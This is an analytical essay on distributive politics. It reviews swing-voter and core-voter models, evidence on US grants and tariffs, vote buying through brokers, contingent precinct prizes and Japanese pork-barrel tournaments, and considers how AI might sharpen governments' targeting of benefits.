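The political scientists Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins made the opposing case for core voters in 1986. A party can best predict how its own supporters will respond, so a cautious politician will invest in them first. Suppose that spending on core voters reliably gains 10 votes, while the same spending on swing voters has an equal chance of gaining 24 or none. A party that expects to win narrowly may well prefer the reliable 10. A party that expects to lose by 15 should gamble on the swing voters, since 10 more votes would still leave it behind.

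Which voters a party favors depends on how well it can deliver benefits to them, as well as on what it knows. In Dixit and Londregan's (1994) model, from *The Determinants of Success of Special Interests in Redistributive Politics*, parties that can deliver benefits equally well to any group court the voters who respond most. If each party delivers better to its own supporters, it may reward them instead, as the old city machines did. Suppose a swing voter is one and a half times as responsive as a core voter to each dollar received, but the party can get 90 cents of each dollar to core voters and only 50 to swing voters. A dollar spent on swing voters then has five-sixths of the effect of one spent on core voters. If the party learns to deliver 90 cents to both, swing voters become the better target. Dixit and Londregan add that, in some circumstances, a party machine would tax its core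 voters to pay for winning over others.

The choice also depends on what the party wants the benefit to achieve. *Electoral Institutions and Political Competition* (Cox, 2025) distinguishes persuading voters from getting them to the polls. Swing voters are the natural targets for persuasion, while core voters, who may stay at home, are the natural targets for turnout efforts. *Distributive Politics with Vote and Turnout Buying* (2018) models a governing party that tries to do both without knowing voters' ideology. That party does not necessarily do best by concentrating benefits on either safe or swing districts.

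A party should spend where extra money gains the most votes, after allowing for money lost before it reaches voters and for how confident the party is of their response. The voters this favours can differ between countries. According to *Brokers, Voters, and Clientelism* (2013), loyal voters in a range of developing democracies get more, and swing voters less, than the swing-voter theory predicts. Robinson and Torvik (2009) show that the theory's prediction can reverse where politicians can use violence against voters.

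### What AI could change

AI could change three things in these models: how much a party knows about voters' responses, how cheaply it can deliver a benefit to one person, and how well it can hide that benefit from everyone else.

When parties know more about voters, they concentrate their money on fewer of them. Suppose each of 100 voters seems equally likely to vote left or right, so the parties spend 1 unit of money on each. The parties then learn from better data that 40 are 99 per cent likely to vote left, 40 are 99 per cent likely to vote right and only 20 are undecided. Under the p × (1 − p) rule, they now spend 4.3 units on each undecided voter and 0.17 on each of the others, so the undecided 20 receive 86 per cent of the money.

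Better knowledge of voters could also lead parties to move money from core voters to swing voters. Parties have reason to reward core voters partly because they understand them better. That advantage would disappear if a party could predict everyone's response equally well.

The swing-voter model breaks down when parties have perfect knowledge of voters. Lindbeck and Weibull give an example in which both parties know every voter's preferences exactly and no voter leans either way. Whatever one party promises, the other can offer one voter a little less and everyone else a little more, and win every vote but one. The same situation arises in Myerson's model, where equal treatment loses. *A Theory of Non Democratic Redistribution and Public Good Provision* describes the literature as split over whether parties treat identical citizens equally, and uncertainty explains much of the split. A party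 has a great deal to gain from singling people out if a slightly better offer wins a voter for certain, but little if it only makes the voter slightly more likely to switch.

Losing less of each targeted benefit in delivery has the same effect on public goods as needing fewer voters. If only a fraction d of each unit reaches the intended person, a rival can outbid the public good when G is below d/w, instead of 1/w when nothing is lost, so raising d widens the range of G where this works, just as lowering w does.

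| Share of each unit that reaches the intended voter | Limit when a party needs half the voters | Limit when it needs a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 |
| 75% | 1.5 | 3 |
| 100% | 2 | 4 |

If two parties have the same budget, one that needs half the voters and wastes no money can offer each of them as much as one that needs a quarter of the voters and wastes half its money. Both can therefore outbid the same public goods.

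AI may add little here, because parties can already target benefits quite finely. Lizzeri and Persico point out that their results do not require a separate offer to each person, only that parties can distinguish a fairly large number of groups, for instance by place, age and occupation. If a party can divide the electorate into only 10 equal groups, it must pay six of them, or 60 per cent of voters, to get a majority, and the limit is 1.67. With 100 groups it must pay 51 per cent, and the limit is 1.96. Going from 100 groups to individual voters raises the limit only to 2. Governments could use tax codes and benefit rules to distinguish 100 groups long before AI.

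But those calculations assume that everyone in a group is alike. Two nurses of the same age in the same town may qualify for the same tax credit even though one would never vote for the governing party and the other is undecided. AI would help the party most by telling such people apart and finding a benefit that reaches only the undecided ones. A law that openly gave money to undecided voters would be hard to defend, so the party would also need a neutral-looking rule that happened to pick them out.

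In Lizzeri and Persico's model, hiding favours doesn't help a party, because the people left out already vote for the other side. Hiding them matters once some voters are loyal. Suppose a party needs 51 votes out of 100 and has 30 supporters who will back it even if its rival promises everyone water. It needs to win 21 more votes, and with 100 units to distribute it can offer each of those voters about 4.8. If 10 of the loyal supporters notice the favours and leave in disgust, it needs to win 31 votes and can offer only 3.2 each. If the rival promises water worth 4 to each voter, the party wins only if its favours stay secret.

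Secrecy also weakens the budget limit. The models assume that voters know how much money a party will have and so don't believe promises that add up to more. If each voter saw only their own offer, a party could promise the same money to several people. It could not keep all those promises, so this would work best for a party that did not expect to face the same voters again, or whose voters could not compare offers.

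### If both parties have the same tools

One objection is that if both parties have AI, their advantages from better data would cancel out, as happens with television advertising, and the election would come out roughly as before.

This is right about who wins. In Lizzeri and Persico's model, the rivals have equal budgets and equal power to target benefits, and each expects half the votes. In Lindbeck and Weibull's model, the parties' promises cancel out, so each party expects exactly as many votes as it would have had if neither had promised anything.

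But when both parties can target, their advantages cancel out without making their promises any broader. In the three-group example, each undecided voter then gets 1.74 and each firm supporter gets 0.63, whichever party wins. In Lizzeri and Persico's national vote, each party passes up a public good half the time, so voters get 1.25 on average when the good would have given each of them 1.5.

Neither party can fix this alone. A party that always promised the public good would lose to a rival that bought a majority with cash, so even politicians who would rather provide clean water have to compete for the smaller group. If both parties gave up targeting together, neither would hurt its chances of winning, so a law might solve the problem, though good intentions probably would not.

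Competition does protect voters in another way. In these models, parties promise the whole budget to the public because a rival could outbid any party that tried to keep some of it. In selectorate theory, however, a leader who can win support for less money can keep the difference. So where rivals have equal tools, cheaper support probably means larger rewards for the favoured voters and little left over for the politicians.

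It also matters whether candidates favour the same voters at every election. In Myerson's model, they choose whom to favour at random, so someone who does badly at one election may do well at the next, and the favours could roughly even out over a lifetime. In the swing-voter model, the same people do badly every time until their opinions change. If both parties had better data, this could get worse, because they would agree more closely about whom to neglect.

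The parties may not have equal tools. A governing party controls the treasury and may be able to use the state's records, while the opposition can only make promises. Suppose the budget is one unit per voter and each party needs half the votes. The government can get 90 per cent of what it spends to the voters it chooses, but the opposition can get only 50 per cent to its own. The opposition then does better by promising a public good worth 1.5 units to every voter than by targeting. The government can outbid that promise for half the voters with about 83 per cent of the budget and keep the rest.

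## Do governments favour swing constituencies?

Governments seem to give slightly more to places that either main party could win, though some careful studies find no such advantage. If governments set policy only for swing constituencies, the effective winning coalition would be tiny. The more equally governments treat voters in safe seats, the larger that coalition must be.

Much of the best evidence comes from the United States, where the Electoral College makes it fairly clear which voters a president most needs to please, and the federal government publishes where it spends its money.

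### Tariffs

In October 1996, a month before a presidential election, the Clinton administration got Mexico to accept a minimum price for the tomatoes it sold in the United States. Florida growers had asked for protection from cheap Mexican winter tomatoes. Both parties hoped to win Florida, and one official told a reporter that the state had 25 electoral votes and Mexico had none.

The economists Ma and McLaren (2018), in *A Swing-State Theorem, with Evidence*, tested whether American tariffs follow this logic across all industries. A tariff on tyres raises their price in every state, but the gains go mostly to the states that make them. For each industry, Ma and McLaren estimated how much a slightly higher tariff would benefit people in swing states and how much it would cost everyone else. A government that cared equally about both groups would stop raising the tariff when the next increase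 would cost one group as much as it gave the other. If a government instead stops when the next increase would give people in swing states $77 and cost everyone else $100, it is valuing a dollar outside the swing states the same as 77 cents inside them.

They used the tariffs of 1996, soon after a world trade agreement had reset them, and the tariffs on Mexican goods before the North American Free Trade Agreement. They used census data to measure how much people in each state earned from each industry. In their preferred version, a state counts as a swing state if the two main parties finished less than 5 percentage points apart.

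The data clearly show that swing states are not the only ones that count. If they were, the model implies that tariffs would have been about 184 per cent on tyres and 180 per cent on coal, both of which were produced disproportionately in swing states, and that imported printed goods would have received a large subsidy. The actual tariffs on these products were no higher than 3.5 per cent.

*A Swing-State Theorem, with Evidence* (Ma, McLaren and Chalak, 2026) estimates that a voter outside the swing states counts 82 per cent as much as a swing-state voter. The 2018 version put the figure at 77 per cent, and an earlier draft by McLaren and Ma put it at 70. Even the latest estimate leaves a gap of 18 per cent, which is large compared with the effect of lobbying. A well-known study that Ma and McLaren cite found that people outside organised lobbies counted about 98 per cent as much as people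 inside them.

The estimate is fragile. It depends on how strongly imports respond to prices, which is hard to measure, and random errors in that measurement can make the government look biased towards swing states when it is not. Ma and McLaren therefore also ran the regression in reverse, so that the same errors would hide a bias instead of creating one. The 2018 estimates ranged from about 20 per cent to slightly above 100, and the figure of 77 summarises them. The list of swing states is also debatable. Texas qualified because Ross Perot, a Texan running as an independent, helped keep the Republican margin there below 5 points. The model also leaves out the effect of tariffs on wages and employment, although jobs are central to the politics of trade.

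### Grants to counties

In *Presidential Particularism and Divide-the-Dollar Politics* (2015), the political scientists Kriner and Reeves studied the federal grants that each American county received from 1984 to 2008. They count a state as a swing state if the losing presidential candidate averaged at least 45 per cent of the two-party vote over the previous three elections, and as a core state if the sitting president's party averaged 55 per cent or more. They use regressions to compare each county with itself as its state moves between these categories. About three-quarters of counties were in a state that became or stopped being a swing state during the period.

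A county received about 4 per cent more in grants when its state was a swing state than when it was hostile to the president. In 2008, the typical American lived in a county that received $428 million, so the extra was about $17 million. The extra was larger in core states, at $28 million. The table shows how both differences changed with the electoral calendar.

| County's state | Extra grants in other years | Extra grants in presidential election years |
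|---|---|---|
| Swing state | $13.5 million | $27.8 million |
| Core state | $28.7 million | $28.3 million |

The premium for swing states doubled in election years. It reached $35.6 million when the president was running again and $21 million when he was leaving office. This timing is the best evidence that presidents wanted votes, since a county's need for roads or teachers doesn't follow a four-year cycle. Presidents can also influence this spending because they appoint the officials who draft budgets and award many of the grants, while members of Congress have little reason to favour presidential swing states.

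Within swing states, the money went disproportionately to counties that already voted for the president's party. Such a county got $12.6 million more than a similar county elsewhere in the same state. Presidents who favour swing states may therefore be trying to get their own supporters to the polls where turnout could decide the election, rather than trying to win over swing voters.

Kriner and Reeves's margins of error are probably too narrow. When Ohio becomes a swing state, all 88 of its counties change status together. If Ohio receives more federal money that year for an unrelated reason, that one coincidence will look like 88 pieces of evidence for the theory. Kriner and Reeves allow for links between a county's results in different years, but not for links between counties in the same state. The 4 per cent estimate could still be right, but it is less certain than a sample of 76,937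 observations suggests.

A president's policy priorities can also send more money to core states without any intent to favour them. Suppose the education department sends 60 per cent of its grants to Democratic areas and the interior department sends 40 per cent, and each has $100 million to give. Democratic areas get half the total. A Democratic president who believes in spending more on schools then moves $40 million from the interior department to the education department. The Democratic share rises to 54 per cent, although neither department has changed how it chooses recipients.

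In *Particularism or Policy*, Fu (2023) finds evidence that the core-state premium comes from which agencies distribute the money. He reproduced the premium with the same county data, but it disappeared when he compared grants from the same agency. More money had gone through agencies that shared the president's ideology or worked on his stated priorities, and those agencies' grants tended to go to his supporters. The premium was also larger when the president's party was strong, whereas a president trying to build up his party should favour supporters most when it is weak.

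Fu's result concerns core states, so it doesn't explain why swing states got more in election years. It also doesn't mean that core supporters have little influence, because a president may choose his priorities partly to please them. But it does affect what to expect from AI, because a president who funds schools out of conviction doesn't need AI to identify persuadable voters more accurately when deciding where to spend that money.

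### Why another study finds nothing

*Testing Models of Distributive Politics using Exit Polls to Measure Voters’ Preferences* (Larcinese, Snyder and Testa, 2010) examined federal spending in each state from 1978 to 2002. It found no advantage for states with many independent voters, or for states where the two parties had similar numbers of supporters. It found weak evidence that states with more of the president's supporters got more. The version published in 2012 also found no advantage for swing voters or battleground states.

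Larcinese and colleagues were mainly concerned that most studies use votes to identify swing areas, although government spending may itself change votes. Suppose a region full of undecided voters gets a new hospital and then votes heavily for the government. A researcher who looks only at the votes will see a loyal region that got a hospital and conclude that the government rewards loyalty. Larcinese and colleagues simulated elections in which they knew the true rule for sharing out money. Analyses based on votes often showed rewards for loyal supporters where there were none, and usually understated the rewards for swing voters.

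They therefore used exit polls, in which people leaving a polling station say whether they normally think of themselves as Democrats, Republicans or independents. These answers change much less from one election to the next than votes do.

| | Kriner and Reeves | Larcinese and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | County | State |
| Spending | Grants | All spending, spending other than payments to individuals, and grants |
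| Evidence of "swing" | Past presidential votes | Party loyalties in exit polls |
| Period | 1984–2008 | 1978–2002 |
| Swing-state advantage | About 4 per cent | None found |

The disagreement may come partly from the type of spending studied. Grants made up only 10 to 15 per cent of the federal spending in Kriner and Reeves's data. An extra 4 per cent on grants would raise a state's total federal spending by about half a per cent, which would almost certainly be too small to detect in a comparison of 50 states. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Larcinese and colleagues also looked at grants alone and still found no advantage.

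The two studies also define swing states differently. In parts of the South in the 1980s, many people called themselves Democrats but voted for Republican presidents. Exit polls could make such a state look safely Democratic even when its presidential vote was close. A state can also have many independents and still vote reliably for one party. Presidents presumably care most about whether they might win or lose a state, so past votes may be the better guide to how they behave, even though spending can affect those votes. But Larcinese and colleagues also tried measures based on votes, and still found no consistent advantage for close states.

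That leaves the difference between counties and states. Suppose a state has one urban county that gets $900 million in grants and nine rural counties that get $10 million each. If grants to the rural counties rise by 10 per cent and the urban county's stay the same, the average increase across the ten counties is 9 per cent, but the state's total rises by only 0.9 per cent. Kriner and Reeves's method appears to give each county equal weight, so extra money for many small counties could produce their result while barely changing state totals.

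Kriner and Reeves mention a study by the political scientist John Hudak that falls between the two. He looked at grants to states from 1996 to 2008 and found a modest advantage for swing states, but no increase in election years. Together, the studies suggest that presidents may tilt a small part of the budget towards swing states by a few per cent. A larger effect on the whole budget would probably have shown up in the state totals.

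### Other countries

Studies outside the United States more often find that governments favour closely contested areas. Larcinese and colleagues describe a 2002 study by the economists Matz Dahlberg and Eva Johansson of the Swedish central government's grants for environmental projects. Dahlberg and Johansson used a national election survey to estimate the share of swing voters in each of 20 regions, and found that the regions that mattered most electorally were more successful in getting grants. Using a survey reduces the risk of mistaking an effect of the spending for its cause, but one programme in 20 regions is limited evidence.

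Larcinese and colleagues also cite evidence that marginal seats in Australia got more than their share of grants for community sport, and that central government aid in Britain went disproportionately to marginal areas. In Canada, closer contests attracted more spending, at least in seats held by the opposition. In India, the states that did best were both closely contested and governed by a party aligned with the national government. Spain seems to fit the core-voter theory better.

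Results may be stronger abroad partly because the American president has to share control of spending. Congress protects its power over the budget, its committees have their own priorities, and state governments influence where many grants go. In a parliamentary system, a minister whose party has a majority often faces fewer obstacles. The choice of programmes may also contribute to the difference. Researchers tend to study programmes where ministers had wide discretion, such as grants for sports clubs, and a strong bias in those is weak evidence of bias in pensions or hospitals, which cost far more.

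*Distributive Politics Around the World* (Golden and Min, 2013) reviewed more than 150 studies of over three dozen countries other than the United States and found few systematic results. The studies address different questions, and many lack the data to test one theory against another.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a favour. Golden and Min point out that a new road in a rich country may mainly benefit the firms that build it, while a first paved road in a poor country can transform life for a whole community. A government job may be a reward for a party worker or part of a plan to reduce unemployment, and spending records rarely show which.

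Researchers also need to know how the money would have been shared if politics had played no part. Suppose swing districts get 20 per cent more per resident from a jobs programme, but also have 20 per cent more unemployed people per resident. Comparing spending alone would suggest favouritism, even though spending per unemployed person was the same everywhere. Golden and Min therefore argue for studying what citizens need, and what would benefit them most, before asking how politics has distorted the way money is shared.

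### Energy grants withdrawn from Democratic states

A recent American case avoids much of this problem because the government admitted its motive. In October 2025, the Department of Energy cancelled 315 awards, worth about $7.56 billion, for 223 projects. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026), all but one of the recipients were in states that Kamala Harris won in 2024, and the exception was in Canada. The government accepted that a primary reason for choosing these grants was that their recipients were in Democratic states. It also accepted that the grants in the lawsuit were comparable to grants elsewhere that it had kept. In one methane-monitoring programme, the department cancelled awards to recipients in California and Illinois but kept substantively identical ones in Oklahoma and Pennsylvania.

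The government later went further, accepting in a court document that it ended the grants "based solely on the political identity of the grant recipient's state" (ABC News, *Trump administration admits grants for clean energy were canceled based on politics*, 2026). Energy Secretary Chris Wright had repeatedly denied that politics played a part. *Wright's Hairsplitting Statements About Canceled Energy Grants in Blue States* (McDonald, 2026) contrasts those denials with the admission by the department's own lawyers that the recipients' states were the only reason it cancelled these awards and not others.

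The case is good evidence of partisan treatment, but it doesn't show whether the administration was favouring core states or swing states. Donald Trump won all seven battleground states in 2024, so sparing every state he had won also spared all the battlegrounds. Harris won two of the states that lost grants, New Hampshire and Minnesota, by less than 5 points, and a president interested only in winning more states would have had a reason to spare them. The choice of states seems to fit punishing opponents better than courting swing voters.

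The targeting was also very crude. About six million people in California voted for Trump, and the cuts did not distinguish between them and their neighbours. The administration needed only a map of election results, not AI, to cancel the grants. Better data might have let it spare projects that employed or served its supporters.

The courts have provided some protection. In January 2026, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that cancelling seven of the grants, worth $27.6 million, violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The government had compared its decision to ordinary pork-barrel spending, in which politicians win money for their own districts. Mehta replied that the government had offered no rational link between how a state voted and the department's energy priorities. Axios' *Judge sides with blue states against Trump grant cancellations* (2026) notes that the ruling did not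 mention the other cancelled grants. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *City of Saint Paul v. Wright*, the court refused in April to add an injunction.

In June, a judge overturned the cancellation of another $82.1 million in grants for 11 projects in five states (DiGangi, 2026, *Judge overturns DOE's cancellation of $82.1M in clean energy grants*). Together, the two rulings cover at most $110 million, about 1.5 per cent of the money the department withdrew.

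The plaintiffs in the January case won largely because the government conceded the facts. Winning such a case might be much harder if officials used a model to find a neutral-looking rule, such as a limit on project size or a preference for certain technologies, that excluded most opponents. The plaintiffs would then have to show that officials chose the rule for its political effect, and the officials might not have written that reason down.

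### Does the money win votes?

If targeted spending doesn't change votes, a government gains little by knowing exactly where to send it. The evidence on whether it does is again divided. Larcinese and colleagues compared how individuals voted with how much federal money their states had received, taking account of party loyalty and ideology. Total spending had no clear effect on support for the party in office in elections for president, governor or senator, while party loyalty had a large effect. But Kriner and Reeves had found in 2012 that voters did reward presidents for the share of federal spending that reached their local communities.

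Local results may be the better test, because people are more likely to notice a new clinic in their own county than a rise in total spending across their state. But both kinds of study have the same problem, which is that governments may spend most where they expect to lose votes. Suppose a president is about to lose 3 points in a county, and a grant wins back 2 of them. The county will have received extra money and still moved 1 point against him, so the grant will look useless or even harmful.

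The effect can also be hard to see when both parties offer a group the same benefits. The group's votes don't change, although either party would lose votes by withdrawing its offer. Larcinese and colleagues make a similar point about expectations. If voters already expect a new road, building it may not change their votes, but the government could still lose support by breaking its promise.

Targeted spending can also lose votes if people elsewhere find out about it. In a 2009 CBS poll that Kriner and Reeves cite, 68 per cent of Americans said that pork-barrel spending was unacceptable. That gives a government some reason to keep its targeting modest, or to hide it.

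Politicians may target money even if it wins few votes, because they believe it works or because taxpayers bear most of the cost if it doesn't. The election-year rise in grants suggests that presidents have thought targeting worth trying, but it doesn't show that they were right.

### Testing for an effect of AI

These studies provide a baseline for how much governments favoured swing constituencies with older tools. The tariff data come from the 1990s, and the two main data sets on American spending end in 2002 and 2008. If researchers found a larger bias today, AI would be only one possible cause. American elections have also become closer and the parties more hostile. Kriner and Reeves argued in 2015 that presidents probably already had stronger reasons than in the past to favour particular places.

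A good test would compare government agencies that start using AI to choose recipients or predict political effects with similar agencies that don't. Suppose both groups originally gave swing counties 4 per cent more than other counties with the same needs. This premium then rises to 9 per cent in the group that adopts AI and to 6 per cent in the other. The estimated effect of AI is the first group's 5-point rise minus the second's 2-point rise, or 3 points. The subtraction removes the rise that would have happened without AI, provided that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

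That assumption could easily be wrong, because an administration that already plans to favour swing counties has a reason to buy better software. Researchers could look for agencies that adopted AI for an unrelated reason, such as an expired contract or a legal requirement to detect fraud. They could also check grants that follow a fixed legal formula. AI shouldn't change who gets those in the short run, so if swing counties started getting more of them too, something else would probably be responsible.

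Researchers would need to identify swing counties using surveys or forecasts from before the government distributed the money. They would also have to measure need with something politicians couldn't adjust, such as unemployment or the scores officials gave applications before ministers saw them.

An effect of 3 points would be hard to detect. To have an 80 per cent chance of finding it, a study needs a standard error (the typical size of a chance error in the estimate) of about 1.1 points. Kriner and Reeves report a standard error of 0.6 points for their election-year increase, but the true one could be several times larger because spending in counties of the same state rises and falls together. One election would probably not provide enough data, so researchers might have to combine several elections or countries.

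A study of counties could also miss the most important change. If AI let a government identify persuadable voters wherever they lived, the government could send money directly to them instead of favouring swing counties. Within a national electorate or a single swing state, this would spread the money over more places but concentrate it on fewer voters. The extra money going to swing counties would fall even though the government was targeting voters more precisely.

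To detect that, researchers would need records of who received discretionary benefits, such as business loans or relief payments, and an estimate of how persuadable each person was. They could then check whether persuadable people got more than others with the same needs, and whether the gap grew after an agency adopted AI. Few governments would want to release these records, but an auditor with legal access could run the comparison without publishing anyone's name.

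A government could move road money from safe districts to swing districts without cutting spending on clean air. To test selectorate theory's prediction about public goods, researchers should therefore also measure whether governments that adopt AI shift money from benefits for everyone to benefits they can target.

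## Can parties reward the voters they need when the ballot is secret?

A party can reward its voters despite the secret ballot, but rewarding them in groups is much easier than rewarding them one at a time. Election officials publish how each town or ward voted, but not how any one resident voted. A party that wants to pay for individual votes has to rely on local knowledge, trust and bluff, and it wastes a lot of money.

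### Buying votes one at a time

A party that gives a voter $20 before an election can't check how that person votes. If it promises to pay afterwards instead, voters know it will have little reason to do so once it has won. Neither side can enforce the deal in court, because it is usually illegal. Gonzalez-Ocantos and Oliveros (2019), in *Clientelism in Latin American Politics*, mention campaigns against vote buying that advise people to accept the gift and vote as they like.

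Much of the money also goes to people whose votes it won't change, because some would have voted for the party anyway and others never will. There is rarely enough to go round. *Pivotal Patronage* (Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2009) retells the story of an Argentine party worker who had ten tiny bags of food to win over 40 neighbours. It also cites surveys from Argentina and Chicago in which people who had received favours were no more likely to support the party than people who hadn't.

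Yet parties keep trying, in some places on a larger scale than voters admit. In a survey of three Argentine provinces in 2001–2002, 7 per cent of people said they had received a gift or favour during the campaign, but 44 per cent said parties had handed out goods in their neighbourhood. Researchers have since used a method that keeps each person's answer hidden. They give half the sample a list of campaign activities and ask only how many each person experienced. The other half get the same list with one more item, being offered a gift for their vote. If the first group averages 2.00 activities and the second 2.24, the difference implies that about 24 per cent of people had such an offer. In Nicaragua this method gave 24.3 per cent, though only 2.4 per cent said so when asked directly. In Chile, Bolivia and Uruguay the list and the direct question gave similar results.

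Parties usually get round the secret ballot by using brokers, local people who hand out favours and know the recipients personally. *Testing the Theory of Broker-Mediated Distribution* (Stokes, Dunning and colleagues, 2014) quotes a broker in Córdoba who had worked in the same place for 20 years and claimed to know who was a Peronist and who might become one. Another Argentine broker thought neighbours who had voted the wrong way gave themselves away by avoiding eye contact.

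Some brokers have found ways to learn how people voted. In the 1890s, New Jersey's voting machines made different noises for different choices. Indian parties have kept a running count by having officials empty the ballot box frequently, and there are stories from Mexico of brokers who made voters film themselves voting with their phones. But brokers don't need to monitor votes if poor voters believe that they can, and that they will stop their benefits if they vote the wrong way.

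Brokers can also pay for public acts, such as attending a rally or turning out to vote. Paying for turnout makes most sense with core voters, because the party can trust them to vote for it. Many exchanges work without enforcement. Gonzalez-Ocantos and Oliveros describe studies in which voters returned a favour out of gratitude, or kept supporting a party so that they would keep receiving medicine and building materials. In Peru, where parties are too weak to have permanent brokers, candidates hand out gifts to draw crowds to their rallies, knowing that they can't enforce how the recipients vote.

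Brokers know far more about the voters than their bosses do, and they can exploit this. A broker given money to win over 40 undecided people can bring 40 loyal ones to a rally for less and keep the difference, because the boss sees only that 40 people came. This is one explanation for the finding in *Brokers, Voters, and Clientelism* that firm loyalists get most of the gifts. Other researchers think party leaders intend this, since a party that neglects its base will eventually lose it.

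### A prize for the most loyal precinct

Smith and Bueno de Mesquita's solution replaces individual bargains with a "contingent prize." The party promises a group benefit, such as a clinic, to whichever precinct gives it the most votes. The party needs only the published count from each precinct, and it delivers the benefit after the election, so nobody can collect it first and then vote for another party.

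Their example has three precincts with three voters each. The party needs five of the nine votes to win. If it wins, it gives the prize to the most supportive precinct, and precincts that tie for first place have equal chances of getting it. The table shows the effect of one first-precinct voter's vote in four situations, which differ in how the other eight people vote.

| Other votes for the party (her precinct, second, third) | Her precinct's chance of the prize if she votes for the party | If she votes against it | Does she decide who wins? |
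|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 3 | 1/3 | 0 | No |
| 2, 2, 2 | Certain | 1/3 | No |
| 1, 2, 1 | 1/2 | 0 | Yes |
| 0, 3, 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

In the first row, everyone else supports the party, so it wins whatever she does. If she votes for it, each of the three precincts gives it three votes, and hers has a one in three chance of getting the clinic. If she votes against it, her precinct gives it only two votes and gets nothing. Voting for the party is therefore worth a third of the clinic's value to her, even though her vote has no influence over who governs. The same is true with 3,000 voters in each precinct, provided everyone else backs the party.

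If the other voters are less united, each situation has some probability, and averaging over all of them gives her typical influence.

| Chance that each other voter backs the party | Chance that she decides who wins | Average rise in her precinct's chance of the prize if she backs the party |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27% | 24 points |
| 70% | 14% | 33 points |
| 90% | 0.5% | 35 points |
| 100% | 0 | 33 points |

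The more certain the party is to win, the more voters base their choice on the prize. This can keep a party in power even if nobody likes it. For example, if the clinic is worth 3 units to each person in the winning precinct and all nine people vote for the party, each can expect to gain 1 unit. If the party's policies also leave every voter 5 units worse off than its rival's would, all nine would be better off under the rival. But anyone who switches alone gives up the expected 1 unit and still lives under the party's policies. Smith and Bueno de Mesquita write that every voter may therefore want a reformer to win but want other people to provide the votes.

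The promise of a prize is more believable than a promise to an individual, because the party will want to offer a prize again at the next election, and voters will stop competing for it if the party once fails to hand it over. When the party is sure to win with the prize and sure to lose without it, it does best to hand over any prize that costs less than the value it places today on its next term in office.

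With a contingent prize, the party still needs five votes out of nine, but it has to reward only three people. The prize also gives the party a reason to spend less on public goods. If the party shared the prize regardless of the result, or drew lots for it, each extra unit of prize would be worth a third of a unit to the average voter. When precincts compete for the prize, an extra unit influences their votes more than that, so the party does better to raise taxes, cut public goods and offer a bigger prize. Smith and Bueno de Mesquita give the example of George Washington Plunkitt of Tammany Hall, the Democratic machine in New York, who brought clothes and shelter to fire victims in strongly Democratic neighbourhoods when he could have worked for a building code that prevented fires.

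### How far the result stretches

The figure of a third depends on a three-way tie, in which a precinct loses the whole prize if one of its votes is missing. Real precincts differ in size, and some of their residents don't vote. *Prizes, Groups and Pivotal Voting in a Poisson Voting Game* (Smith, LaGatta and Bueno de Mesquita, 2012), a later paper by the same two political scientists and a mathematician, allows for both and describes the earlier example as highly stylised. In the new model, a voter's influence over the prize shrinks with the square root of her group's size, so a member of a group 100 times as large has a tenth of the influence.

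In an electorate of 100,000 in which 31 per cent are expected to vote for one party and 30 per cent for the other, a voter has less than one chance in two million of deciding who wins. If the voters belong to three equal groups, her vote raises her group's chance of the prize by about 0.3 percentage points, which is thousands of times more. Even so, a clinic worth $1,000 to her gives her only a $3 incentive to vote, compared with $333 in the three-voter precinct. Contingent prizes should therefore work best where the groups are small or the prize is very large. Elsewhere they probably only add to the other reasons people have for voting.

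Small differences between precincts can also grow. If one person in the third precinct is known to oppose the party and everyone else supports it, the third precinct can't get more than two votes, so it can't win the prize. Its other residents then have no reason to back a party they dislike, while voters in the first two precincts have a stronger reason to do so, worth half the prize. *Contingent Prize Allocation and Pivotal Voting* (2011), the published version of the argument, offers this as an explanation of why some places become solidly loyal to one party. A party may therefore leave a whole precinct out of its effective winning coalition because of a few stubborn opponents.

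Officials could remedy this cheaply by mixing the ballots from all the precincts in a district before counting them, so that the party couldn't tell which precinct deserved the prize. Smith and Bueno de Mesquita suggest trying this in randomly chosen cities or provinces, which would also test the theory.

### Japan's towns, 1980–2000

Parties have rewarded and punished whole areas for how they voted. In Chicago, each ward's say on Democratic committees depended on how many Democratic votes it delivered. Lee Kuan Yew's government in Singapore withheld public housing benefits from districts that didn't support it strongly enough. The best test comes from Japan, where the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) governed for almost all of the period from 1955 to 2000.

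*A Tournament Theory of Pork Barrel Politics* (Catalinac, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2020) covers about 3,300 Japanese municipalities over seven elections. Municipalities had to provide roads, schools, sewers and fire protection, but could raise only about a third of the money themselves. Much of the rest came from the central government, partly as grants for particular projects. LDP members of parliament spent a lot of time lobbying officials for these grants. Japan publishes votes by municipality, so each member could see which towns had supported him.

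Catalinac and colleagues ranked the towns in each district by the share of eligible voters who had backed a winning LDP candidate, and then looked at grants in the following year. Their theory says that money should rise with rank, and rise fastest near the top. A contest for first place gives everyone a reason to compete, whereas if each town's money simply matched its share of the candidate's votes, one person staying at home would cost the town almost nothing. (A fixed target, such as a school for any town that gives the party 60 per cent, has a different weakness, since votes don't matter in a town that is sure to pass or fail. Smith and Bueno de Mesquita (2019), in *Motivating political support with group-based rewards*, work out when a contest beats fixed offers of this sort.)

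Higher-ranked towns did get larger grants. In a district of 21 towns, for example, a town that rose from second place to first could expect about 3,300 yen ($28) more per head, or 10 per cent of the average grant. Moving up within the bottom half of the ranking made little difference.

The 10 per cent figure probably overstates what a town gained by moving up the ranking. It comes from comparing different towns in the same district, and the top towns may have had other advantages, such as a well-connected mayor. When Catalinac and colleagues compared each town with itself over time, and allowed for the grants it already received, moving from last place to first brought only about 3 to 5 per cent more. They point out that loyal towns tend to stay loyal, which makes the effect hard to detect by comparing a town with itself. The true figure may lie between these estimates.

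Other checks also suggest that towns were rewarded for their votes. Towns that fell from first or second place got less money after the next election. Support for winners from other parties brought a town no extra money, and support for LDP candidates who lost was followed by smaller grants. The study can't show whether voters turned out because they wanted the grants, which is the other half of the theory.

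One surprising prediction is that a politician has to offer more public money when the towns in his district differ in size. He can't openly announce a contest for the money, so voters have to guess whether it will go to the town that gives him the most votes or the one where the largest share of voters back him. If two towns are the same size, the same town wins either way. But if a town of 80,000 voters gives him 35,000 votes and a town of 40,000 gives him 31,000, the larger town wins on votes and the smaller wins on share, by about 78% to 44%. Voters then can't be sure how close the contest is, so they have less reason to compete unless he offers more.

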